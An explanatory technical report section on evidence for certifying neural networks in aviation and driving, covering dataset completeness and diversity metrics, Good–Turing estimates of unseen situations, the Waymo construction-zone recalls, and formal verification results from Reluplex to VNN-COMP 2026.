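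The loop may not converge easily, because completeness and representativeness conflict. Filling every bin that involves at least one rare state moves the data away from the proportions of real operation, while a dataset with exactly those proportions must be enormous to include every rare state. In slides on the MLEAP project, EASA (2024) lists this trade-off among the main lessons. Developers can avoid it by keeping two test sets, one complete and one representative.

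### Experience with aviation data

EASA and Collins Aerospace had tried both kinds of check in 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, their study used a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment, for maintenance crews on the ground. Stefani and colleagues report that the study compared the lengths of individual flight phases with bell-shaped targets, using the chi-squared test and three similar tests. Some data failed even though they seemed to match the target on a graph, and the result depended on how strict the test was. Small or empty bins and a limited dataset made the test less reliable. The German group later had trouble because it had too much data, so the chi-squared test seems to work well only with a moderate amount.

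To check completeness, ForMuLA divided the domain into subspaces by type of mission and operating environment, then checked by eye whether each contained enough examples. Stefani and colleagues object that the study used no numerical measure and did not specify how finely to divide the domain. Checking a chart by eye is sensible with two short lists of categories, but hardly possible with thousands of combinations.

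The MLEAP team found more than 80 methods in the literature and selected about 20 for testing, first on simple datasets and then on aviation tasks. Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as technical requirements and the way developers build the system. A method that isolated each factor would show a developer with a poor result what to fix, but none of the methods tested isolated even a few. Most had been designed for other purposes, and all needed experts to interpret their results.

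One method, principal component analysis, reduces the data to two or three dimensions so that people can inspect them on a plot. A complete dataset should fill the plot evenly, and EASA treats clusters and gaps as possible signs of missing data. MLEAP tried this on a drone collision-avoidance dataset that was complete because it came from the full tables the network was meant to reproduce. According to EASA, the plot still showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance towards sharp manoeuvres. Someone who did not know the dataset's origin might have concluded that data were missing.

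In another test, the team added altered copies of photographs of aircraft damage. The points on the plot became denser, which the team read as better completeness, but covered a smaller area, which it read as worse representativeness. Neuron coverage barely changed, which suggested that the network was learning nothing from the copies. The team also tried four ways of turning speech recordings into numbers to compare them by meaning, but none captured meaning.

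Sometimes a count is more informative. The damage-detection data had 522 test images of dents but only three of lightning strikes, with another 28 for training. Even if the network recognised all three, a tester could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than 63% of lightning strikes. An off-the-shelf tool checked the same images for blur, darkness, odd sizes and duplicates. These checks are useful for cleaning data but cannot make up for the shortage of lightning-strike images.

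Belkacem and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough. They recommend that developers use the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, then use the trained network's behaviour to find weaknesses in the dataset.

### Deriving the conditions from the data

All these checks need a list of conditions and their limits, which experts usually write early in a project. For complicated systems, the experts may not know all the limits or how one limit depends on another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, January 2026) instead calculates the ODD afterwards, from data recorded during operation.

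Their method gives every recorded state a score of 1 at its own position, which falls smoothly towards zero with distance. A new state x receives a score aᵢ(x) from each recorded state i, and the method combines them:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) (1 − a₂(x)) … (1 − aₙ(x))

Two recorded states that each contribute 0.6 give a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A state belongs to the ODD if its combined score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 10% of held-out genuine records would fall outside. If they also include states known to be unacceptable, the method shrinks the influence of nearby records until those states score almost zero.

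The researchers tried this on the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance systems, whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But it identified only 59% of the test points in the true domain for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights never went near large parts of it. Both of these percentages are inflated, since half the test points were deliberately placed close to recorded states.

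The method followed irregular boundaries well. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, a convex shape drawn around the remaining data wrongly included 55% of test points from the missing region. The method wrongly included 4% of those points, and under 1% once it was given examples of states to exclude.

A domain derived this way does not solve the problem of completeness. If developers draw the boundary around their data, the data will cover nearly everything inside it, however little they collected. Developers can still use such a domain honestly if they restrict the system to it and monitor whether the system stays inside. EASA allows an ODD that is narrower than the conditions the wider system will meet. But presenting the derived domain as proof that the data are sufficient is misleading.

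Christensen and colleagues also stress that the result shows where data are dense, which may not be where operation is safe. The domain will include a dangerous state that pilots often enter and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. They intend the method to support expert judgement instead of replacing it. Experts still have to decide which quantities to record, because the derived domain will have no limit on wing ice, for example, if the records have no column for it.

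## How can diversity be measured when the conditions cannot all be listed?

Engineers can add wing ice to a list of operating conditions once somebody thinks of it. For street driving, they would have to think of mattresses on the road, people in costume, mirrored shop fronts and lorries carrying traffic lights. Each of these seems too rare to list, but together they are much less rare. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and each occurs on one drive in 100,000. About one drive in 100 would then include one of them, and a company that recorded 10,000 drives would see about 95 of the 1,000 kinds and miss the rest.

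Developers therefore want to measure a dataset's diversity, meaning how much its samples differ from one another, including in ways nobody listed in advance.

### The Waymo freeway closures

In early November 2026, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

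The company had already recalled its cars for the same kind of error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. It also describes events on 18 May in which seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. By the end of June, Waymo had updated the whole driverless fleet to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow down near them.

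Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the training data had too few pictures of roadworks. In its report on that first recall, filed on 2 July, Waymo left the space for the cause blank and did not mention training data. The filing says that the cars failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. A car that recognises the cones but swerves between them to avoid something else has a planning fault, which more varied pictures of cones might not correct. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy.

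The case does show that listing a condition guarantees little about how a system will handle it. "Construction zone" is an obvious condition for any freeway system, and Waymo had specifically worked on it by June. A second recall in November involved a more specific condition. A Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. A careful engineer would list "officer directing traffic", but probably not "officer disappears from view after giving a signal".

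### Counting distinct images

The Vendi score measures diversity without needing a list of conditions. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where researchers describe a forest by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of ten, but if nine of the ten are very scarce, the number is only a little above one.

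To apply this to images, a developer first chooses a function that gives every pair of images a similarity, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The similarities of n images form a table K with n rows and n columns. Dividing it by n and calculating its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, gives n numbers that add up to 1. If the images fall into groups of identical pictures, and the groups have nothing in common, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply each group's share of the dataset. The score is

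VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where a zero eigenvalue adds nothing to the sum. For two images with a similarity of 0.8, the table divided by 2 has the rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The sum in the brackets comes to 0.325, so the score is 1.38. The two images count as about 1.38 distinct images. They would count as one if they were identical and as two if they had nothing in common.

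This makes the score easy to interpret and quite good at detecting redundant data. If a supplier delivers 10,000 more road images and the score hardly changes, the new images are probably near-copies of ones the developer already had, or at least the similarity function rates them that way.

However, the score depends on proportions as well as variety. A dataset with one picture of an empty road and one of a fallen tree, with a similarity of zero between them, scores 2. Adding eight more copies of the empty road changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the score to 1.38, although the dataset still contains both scenes. A developer could therefore raise the score by deleting ordinary pictures.

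The opposite problem is more serious for safety, because a rare image barely registers. Suppose 10,000 images fall into 100 equal groups that have nothing in common, which gives a score of 100. One further image of something entirely new raises it to only 100.06. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of scores with an adjustable order q, which for values other than 1 are

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

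A low order q gives more weight to rare items, and the original score is the case where q approaches 1. With q = 0.1, the new image raises the score from 100 to 100.7, which is better but still easy to overlook. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates.

Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score very highly, because no two noisy images are alike. A batch of frames from a broken camera could therefore look like an excellent addition to a dataset. They recommend using the score only alongside a measure of quality.

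### Who decides what is similar?

The formula doesn't specify where the 0.8 comes from. The simplest choice is to compare pixels, but by that measure the same street is very different at noon and at dusk, while adding a pedestrian in a grey coat hardly changes a picture of a grey wall. Friedman and Dieng found that comparing pixels mainly picked up broad differences in lightness and colour.

Most researchers instead run each image through a trained network and record the outputs of a late layer, which are 2,048 numbers for the image classifier Inception. Two images are similar if their outputs, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. On photographs of cats, this comparison picked out particular breeds, which is much closer to how a person would tell the images apart.

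The same lists of numbers can show how far one dataset is from another. The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) compares their averages and their spread. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

and the full version extends this to all the features and the correlations between them. If a feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in the training images, and 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in pictures from a new city, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. A developer could use this to find out which of several cities looks least like the training data. Since it works with averages, it is no better than the Vendi score at noticing one strange image in 10,000.

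Both measures are circular because they use one network to judge whether a dataset contains the differences that matter to another. The judging network has already learned from its own data which differences to ignore. Inception was trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, which did not require it to distinguish a row of cones along the hard shoulder from a row across a lane. Two such pictures may therefore come out as nearly identical, even though a car should carry on in the first and leave the lane in the second.

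Measuring diversity with the pedestrian detector itself can be worse, even though it seems more relevant. If its training images included no wheelchair users, it may represent them much as it represents cyclists. Adding pictures of wheelchair users would then barely raise the diversity score, even though the dataset has none. Using a network trained on other data makes this error less likely, but the developer has no general way to find out which differences that network fails to represent.

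### Does a higher score mean a better network?

Developers often call a dataset diverse without measuring its diversity. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines 135 image and text datasets and argues that dataset developers should define diversity, choose a measure that fits the definition, and check that the measure works. Diversity can refer to the content of the images, where they were collected, who appears in them or who labelled them. A set of road images from twelve countries is geographically diverse, but all of the images may have been taken in sunshine.

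The third step, checking the measure, matters most for certification, because a diversity score is useful as evidence only if networks trained on higher-scoring data work better. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, using handwritten digits and about 108,000 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained networks to detect a collapsed lung on five selections of the X-rays and tested them on the same held-out images. The last column gives the chance that a network ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

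| Training images | Vendi score (Inception) | FID from the test images | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Women only | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.76 |
| Men only | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.81 |
| Philips scanner only | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.65 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.55 |

The images from the Philips scanner had the highest Vendi score, higher than that of the full dataset that includes them, yet the network trained on them was the second worst. The best network was trained on the images of men, which had the second-lowest Vendi score. Across the five selections, none of the image scores that work without a reference dataset had a correlation with performance above about 0.4.

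The similarity function also affected the ranking. Among nine sets of digits, the one with artificially thinned digits ranked first when the Vendi score used pixels and eighth when it used Inception. The two sets that scored highest with Inception were among the best for training, but the task was so easy that performance ranged only from 0.989 to 0.994.

FID did better on the X-rays, where the two single-scanner selections were clearly the furthest from the test images and the worst. But FID needs the test images as a reference, so it measures resemblance to a known target rather than diversity. A developer who already had a fair sample of the conditions the network will be used in would need a diversity score less.

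Five selections are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they differ in other ways. The full set had 306 images showing a collapsed lung, while the Imaging Dynamics scanner supplied only 36, which probably explains part of its poor result. A shortage of such images doesn't explain the Philips result, because that scanner supplied 270 of the 306.

That imbalance also meant that a network trained on both scanners could use the look of an image as a clue to the diagnosis, because nearly every Imaging Dynamics X-ray showed a patient without a collapsed lung. When Sourget and colleagues trained on both, the three patients with a collapsed lung in the Imaging Dynamics test images stood out as the hardest cases, but they no longer did after training on Philips images alone. Three patients are weak evidence, but the same mechanism is plausible in driving data. If a developer adds snow to a dataset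 by driving on empty mountain passes, the images become more diverse, but the network may learn to treat snow as a sign that there are no pedestrians.

Results on X-rays and digits don't show whether a diversity score would predict how well a pedestrian detector performs in a new city or in heavy rain. Researchers could test this fairly directly by training the same detector on several equally large sets of road images with different scores, then testing each trained version on images from a city and a season that none of the sets included. Until a score has passed a test like that for the task in question, an assessor has little reason to accept it as more than a way to find duplicates.

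### Estimating what nobody has recorded

A dataset also contains a clue to how much it is missing. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n drives include f₁ types of situation that appear exactly once, the probability that the next drive brings a type not seen before is approximately

P(new) ≈ f₁ / n

With 50 such types in 10,000 drives, about 0.5% of future drives will bring a new type.

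This works because each of the 10,000 drives can be treated as a new drive and compared with the other 9,999. Its situation is missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once in the full set, which is true for 50 of the drives. A real future drive is in much the same position. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the general result, which can also be used to estimate how often situations seen once, twice or any other number of times will return.

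In the example with 1,000 odd situations, about 90 will appear exactly once in 10,000 drives, so the estimate is 0.9%. This matches the actual share of drives that involve the 905 situations the company has never met, although the estimate doesn't identify those situations.

Developers of automated cars have to show something similar. A standard quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) requires evidence that the "residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios" is acceptable. The Good–Turing estimate gives only the chance of meeting a new situation, and the risk also depends on how the car copes. If 0.5% of drives include a new situation and the car handles all but one in 1,000 of these safely, one drive in 200,000 goes wrong. But the one in 1,000 is a guess, because by definition nobody has tested the car in those situations.

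The estimate also depends on what someone decides to count as a type. If a ladder and a mattress on the road both count as "an object on the road", fewer types appear once and the estimate falls. If mattresses of different colours count as separate types, it rises. If every drive counts as its own type, the estimate is 100%. At the other extreme, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) points out that a database with only two very general categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, can reach full coverage. Waymo's autumn incidents would not have counted as new under a broad type such as "freeway roadworks".

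Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect with motion sensors worn by two people. They calculated the share of recordings that belong to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. This share rose when they divided the 14 activities by the tilt of the sensor, which gave 44 types, or by both tilt and movement intensity, which gave 78. With much finer divisions, about 95% of the recordings belonged to types with fewer than five examples. The share was about the same for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

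The agreement between the two figures is less impressive than it looks, because almost any small dataset will give a high percentage if it is divided finely enough. Pal and colleagues also took each type's frequency directly from the data instead of using the Good–Turing correction. This gives any type missing from the data a frequency of zero, so their figures leave out the unseen situations that the method was invented to estimate.

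Like the rule of three, the estimate assumes that drives are independent and resemble later operation. A fleet's drives may not be independent. If seven cars pass through the same unusual roadworks on one day, the records show that type of condition seven times, although the company has met it only once.

Developers can instead estimate how many recordings they need. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this like collecting a full set of coupons from cereal packets. It adds an imaginary category with a chosen frequency to the known ones and draws scenarios at random until every category has appeared. By the rule of three, a single category that makes up one scenario in 10,000 needs about 30,000 recordings for 95% confidence of appearing at least once. If there are 1,000 such categories, seeing all of them with the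 same confidence takes about 99,000. This gives developers a target, but only for categories above the chosen frequency, and the 1,000 unusual situations at the start of this section were each ten times rarer than one in 10,000.

### Synthetic images

Developers who know which images their training data lacks can produce them with a simulator or an image-generating network. Whether these images add diversity depends on where their variety comes from. Friedman and Dieng compared six image generators from 2022 or earlier with the photographs used to train them, and none matched the photographs' Vendi score. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, the best generator scored 24.3, compared with 43.9 for the real photographs. The gap was much smaller on pictures of cats, at 14.9 compared with 15.1. Newer generators may well do better.

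One of their experiments used images made of three handwritten digits, which come in 1,000 combinations. Two generators produced all 1,000, so a developer counting bins would have judged both sets complete. But the real images scored 944, and the generated sets scored 747 and 867. The better generator produced the combinations almost as evenly as they occur in the real data, so uneven proportions cannot explain most of its shortfall.

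A generator can still contribute combinations that its training data lacked, like the red triangle in Park and colleagues' experiment. It might add pedestrians to the snow scenes that the developer recorded on empty passes, which would help break the false link between snow and empty roads. It is much less likely to produce the officer who disappears from view unless someone asks for that case. A simulator has the same limitation.

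Simple alterations sometimes help with more than the condition they imitate. When Sourget and colleagues added digits with artificial swellings to the training set, the network learned to recognise every kind of altered digit more easily, including kinds it had not trained on. Adding thinned digits mostly helped with thinned digits. This difference would have been hard to predict from the alterations, so developers have to try them and measure the result on real images.

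Synthetic images should not be included in the Good–Turing count. If a developer generated a second example of each of the 50 situations that appeared once, the estimate would fall to zero, but just as many future drives would include something new. Synthetic images are more useful once engineers know from a failure what to look for. For example, after a car enters a closed lane, they can simulate thousands of arrangements of cones, signs and parked lorries, but they need recordings of real closures to check whether road crews use those arrangements.

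## Can mathematical proof take the place of testing?

However varied a dataset is, each test checks only one input, and a network may fail on another input right beside it. Formal verification can cover a whole region of inputs at once. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define the task with a precondition, which describes a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to show that

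for every input x: if x meets the precondition, f(x) meets the postcondition

where f is the function that the network computes. The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or run out of time.

For the vertical collision-avoidance system studied at the German Aerospace Center, a verifier could take each bin as a precondition and try to prove that the network never fails inside it. Such proofs could replace millions of tests, but someone would first have to write down what counts as a failure.

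### Bounding and splitting

Take a tiny network with two inputs, both between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The property to prove is that y is always below 0.3. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, each input can take about 5 million values in this range, so a tester would have to try about 25 trillion pairs.

Interval arithmetic computes the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each term lies between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 0.3.

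The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated. They can't both be 0.2, since one difference is always the negative of the other. Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives a tighter bound. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 0.2. These two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.2, which proves the property.

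Verifiers do the same on a larger scale. In bound propagation, they calculate bounds for one layer and use them to calculate bounds for the next. If the bounds show that a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative, the verifier doesn't need to split its ReLU into separate cases. If the bounds are too loose to settle the property, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, treats the two cases separately, and recalculates the bounds in each. It drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property there.

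Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 undecided ReLUs could produce 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This is unlikely to be just a weakness of current programs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 for false or 1 for true, a single ReLU can check whether at least one of them is true:

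1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Many verifiers now use straight lines instead of intervals. If a neuron's sum h lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l) / (u − l)

In the example, with d = x₁ − x₂, the first term is at most 0.1 + 0.5d and the second is at most 0.1 − 0.5d. Adding these bounds cancels d and gives y ≤ 0.2 without any split. However, the lines are only approximate, and when d is zero, each gives 0.1 although both ReLUs are zero. Such errors add up over thousands of neurons, so verifiers often still have to split.

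### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, for instance with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. A set of 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and it scores five options: four kinds of turn and "clear of conflict".

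Earlier work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. It also proved, for 41 networks, that the score of "clear of conflict" stays within a limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Those 41 proofs took about 110 hours in total, and Reluplex timed out on the other four networks.

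It also found a real fault in one network. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but for at least one input it did neither. Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but it turned out to be too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated option for a distant, slow aircraft, but the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which the team decided was acceptable.

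Verifiers have since become much faster. At the 2026 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds each, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

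The table shows the best result by any one tool on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is sensible in a given region | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
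| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives pixel noise | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Label survives pixel noise | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% depends on the mix of tasks. Nearly a third of the tasks involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all of these and 91% of the rest. But the organisers of some image benchmarks removed the easiest tasks, so the success rate on ordinary images would probably be higher. The results for VGG-16 suggest that the number of weights alone doesn't determine whether a proof is possible.

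Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and gave none.

The organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the correct answer or another tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 tasks with small vision transformers, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the tasks with counterexamples, so there was little chance of exposing a mistake. An assessor would need better grounds for trusting the result. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that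 another program can check.

### What nobody can write as a formula

The image properties in the table are forms of local robustness. For one photograph x with the correct label, the requirement is:

for every image x′ in which each pixel value differs from that in x by at most ε: the network gives x′ the same label

This needs only a photograph, its label and a number ε. The property matters because very small changes to an image can be dangerous. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera photograph in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

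"Detects every pedestrian" has a similar form:

for every image x in P: the network reports a pedestrian

Here P is the set of all images that show a pedestrian. A verifier needs P defined in terms of pixel values. That definition is the low-level requirement that developers lacked, which is why they used a network. Better verifiers will not solve this problem, because P must be defined before verification can start.

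The competition came closest with a benchmark that used a reduced version of the object detector YOLO and images of 52 by 52 pixels. Tools had to prove that at least one box would still find the same object after any small change to the pixels. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 tasks and left the other six unsettled. But each proof covered only small changes to one image whose contents were already known. A developer who proved local robustness around 10,000 photographs would have no proof for another photograph unless it was almost identical to one of them. Typical values of ε are 1/255 to 8/255 of the brightness range, and two successive frames from a moving car can easily differ by more than that.

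Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. With ε at 2/255, the more accurate of two networks labelled 85% of the test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 60% would keep their correct label. At 8/255, the figures were 58% and 35%. A detector with such an error rate would be a poor choice for a car, even if its robustness could be proved.

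### Proofs with fewer inputs

Proof is most useful for networks with a few inputs that have a physical meaning. An engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and compare the network's answers with the correct ones from the old lookup table. The same applies whenever a network replaces a program that already works, like the altitude function from Collins Aerospace.

Even then, proving that each piece of advice is sensible doesn't prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks and the aircraft's motion together as a closed loop and concluded that the compressed system was unsafe. A certifier who had seen only the earlier proofs could easily have thought it was safe.

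For small systems, verifiers can now handle the control loop as well. One competition benchmark combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a "safety certificate", a second network that marks certain states as safe. The verifier has to prove that every marked state meets the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system out of those states. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. These systems have only two to six state variables, and a proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model of its motion is accurate.

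A camera image gives a network thousands of inputs, but engineers can sometimes describe the relevant changes with a few numbers. A change in brightness, for example, might add the same amount b to every pixel. The precondition is then a range for b, which excludes carefully chosen pixel changes that lighting could not produce.

The benchmark with indoor objects uses camera movements in this way. Its designers worked out how each pixel varies as a camera slides or turns, and verifiers proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 tasks. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. They may be this small partly because the benchmark gives each pixel its own range, so the proof also has to cover combinations of pixel values that no camera movement would cause.

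Other researchers put an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings, and the verifier treats the generator and controller as one network with these four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 tasks, which involved checking whether the steering command stays close to a simpler formula. In another benchmark, a generator produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 tasks.

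These proofs cover far more variation than pixel noise, but only in pictures the generator can make. If it never draws a puddle or a second aircraft on the taxiway, the proof doesn't cover them, so the simulation gap remains.

### Guarantees with a probability

When a full proof isn't feasible, two of the tools in VNN-COMP can use conformal prediction to give a probability instead. In its simplest form, a tester draws 999 random inputs from the region and records how close each output comes to breaking the property. If a thousandth input is drawn the same way, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to give the worst result. So the chance that the new input does worse than all the others is at most one in 1,000, averaged over repeated draws. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or structure, so it works for networks too large for exact methods.

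As with the rule of three, the result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, so it offers little protection against rare worst cases. A tester who drew random pixel noise would almost certainly never produce the kind of change that the fast gradient sign method makes, and under the guarantee that change would count as practically impossible.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that statistical guarantees are the realistic goal. They doubt that a perfect network exists for any real-world task, because failures are easy to find, and they point out that many desirable properties have no formal specification. They propose estimating how often a network fails, weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation, and then calculating the effect on the whole system.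 This accounts for the possibility that other parts of a car may catch the network's mistakes. But the method depends on representative data as much as ordinary testing does.

Bensalem and colleagues also doubted that traditional verification methods would scale to networks with millions of neurons. The 2026 results for VGG-16 weaken that argument somewhat, at least for small changes to an image, but they don't weaken the point about missing specifications.

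### The arithmetic on the real computer

Most verifiers prove something about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. The installed network rounds. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) gives 2²⁴ again, because the format has no room for the last digit. The order of the steps therefore affects the answer:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0
(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this to sabotage a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a neuron that calculates such a sum and scrambles the classification when the result reveals a particular precision or order of calculation. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.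 Each of the eight verifiers tested missed at least two of the planted faults.

An honest developer's network would not contain such a neuron, and its rounding errors would normally be tiny. In the two-input example, the proof shows that y is at most 0.2, and rounding could not raise it above the limit of 0.3. The danger is greater when an output is very close to the limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit rounding in this way. VNN-COMP has the same problem with borderline counterexamples, some of which are valid on one computer but not on another. The organisers settle these cases by running every counterexample with the same version of the same software.

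Developers can avoid much of the problem by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of every calculation, and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues expect bound propagation to be reliable under those conditions. They also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit. Both approaches are more practical on an aircraft computer that runs one program for years than on a graphics processor that reorders sums to save time. Even with a proof, developers need to run tests on the aircraft's own computer, because a compiler can change the rounding, as happened with the helicopter weight estimator.

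## What will aviation authorities approve today, and on what evidence?

Aviation authorities will consider a neural network only if it stops learning before it enters service and, so far, only where a failure would have limited effects. EASA will consider networks up to Level C, the level for major but not hazardous failures. The FAA has started at Level D, with a function that only advises pilots. Authorities accept other evidence in place of a proof that the network is correct or a reason for each of its weights.

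### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw aircraft software development as a V. They work down the left side from system requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. The W-shaped process that EASA and Daedalean proposed adds a second V for the data and the training. EASA calls their joint report a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for the planned activities that show developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process.

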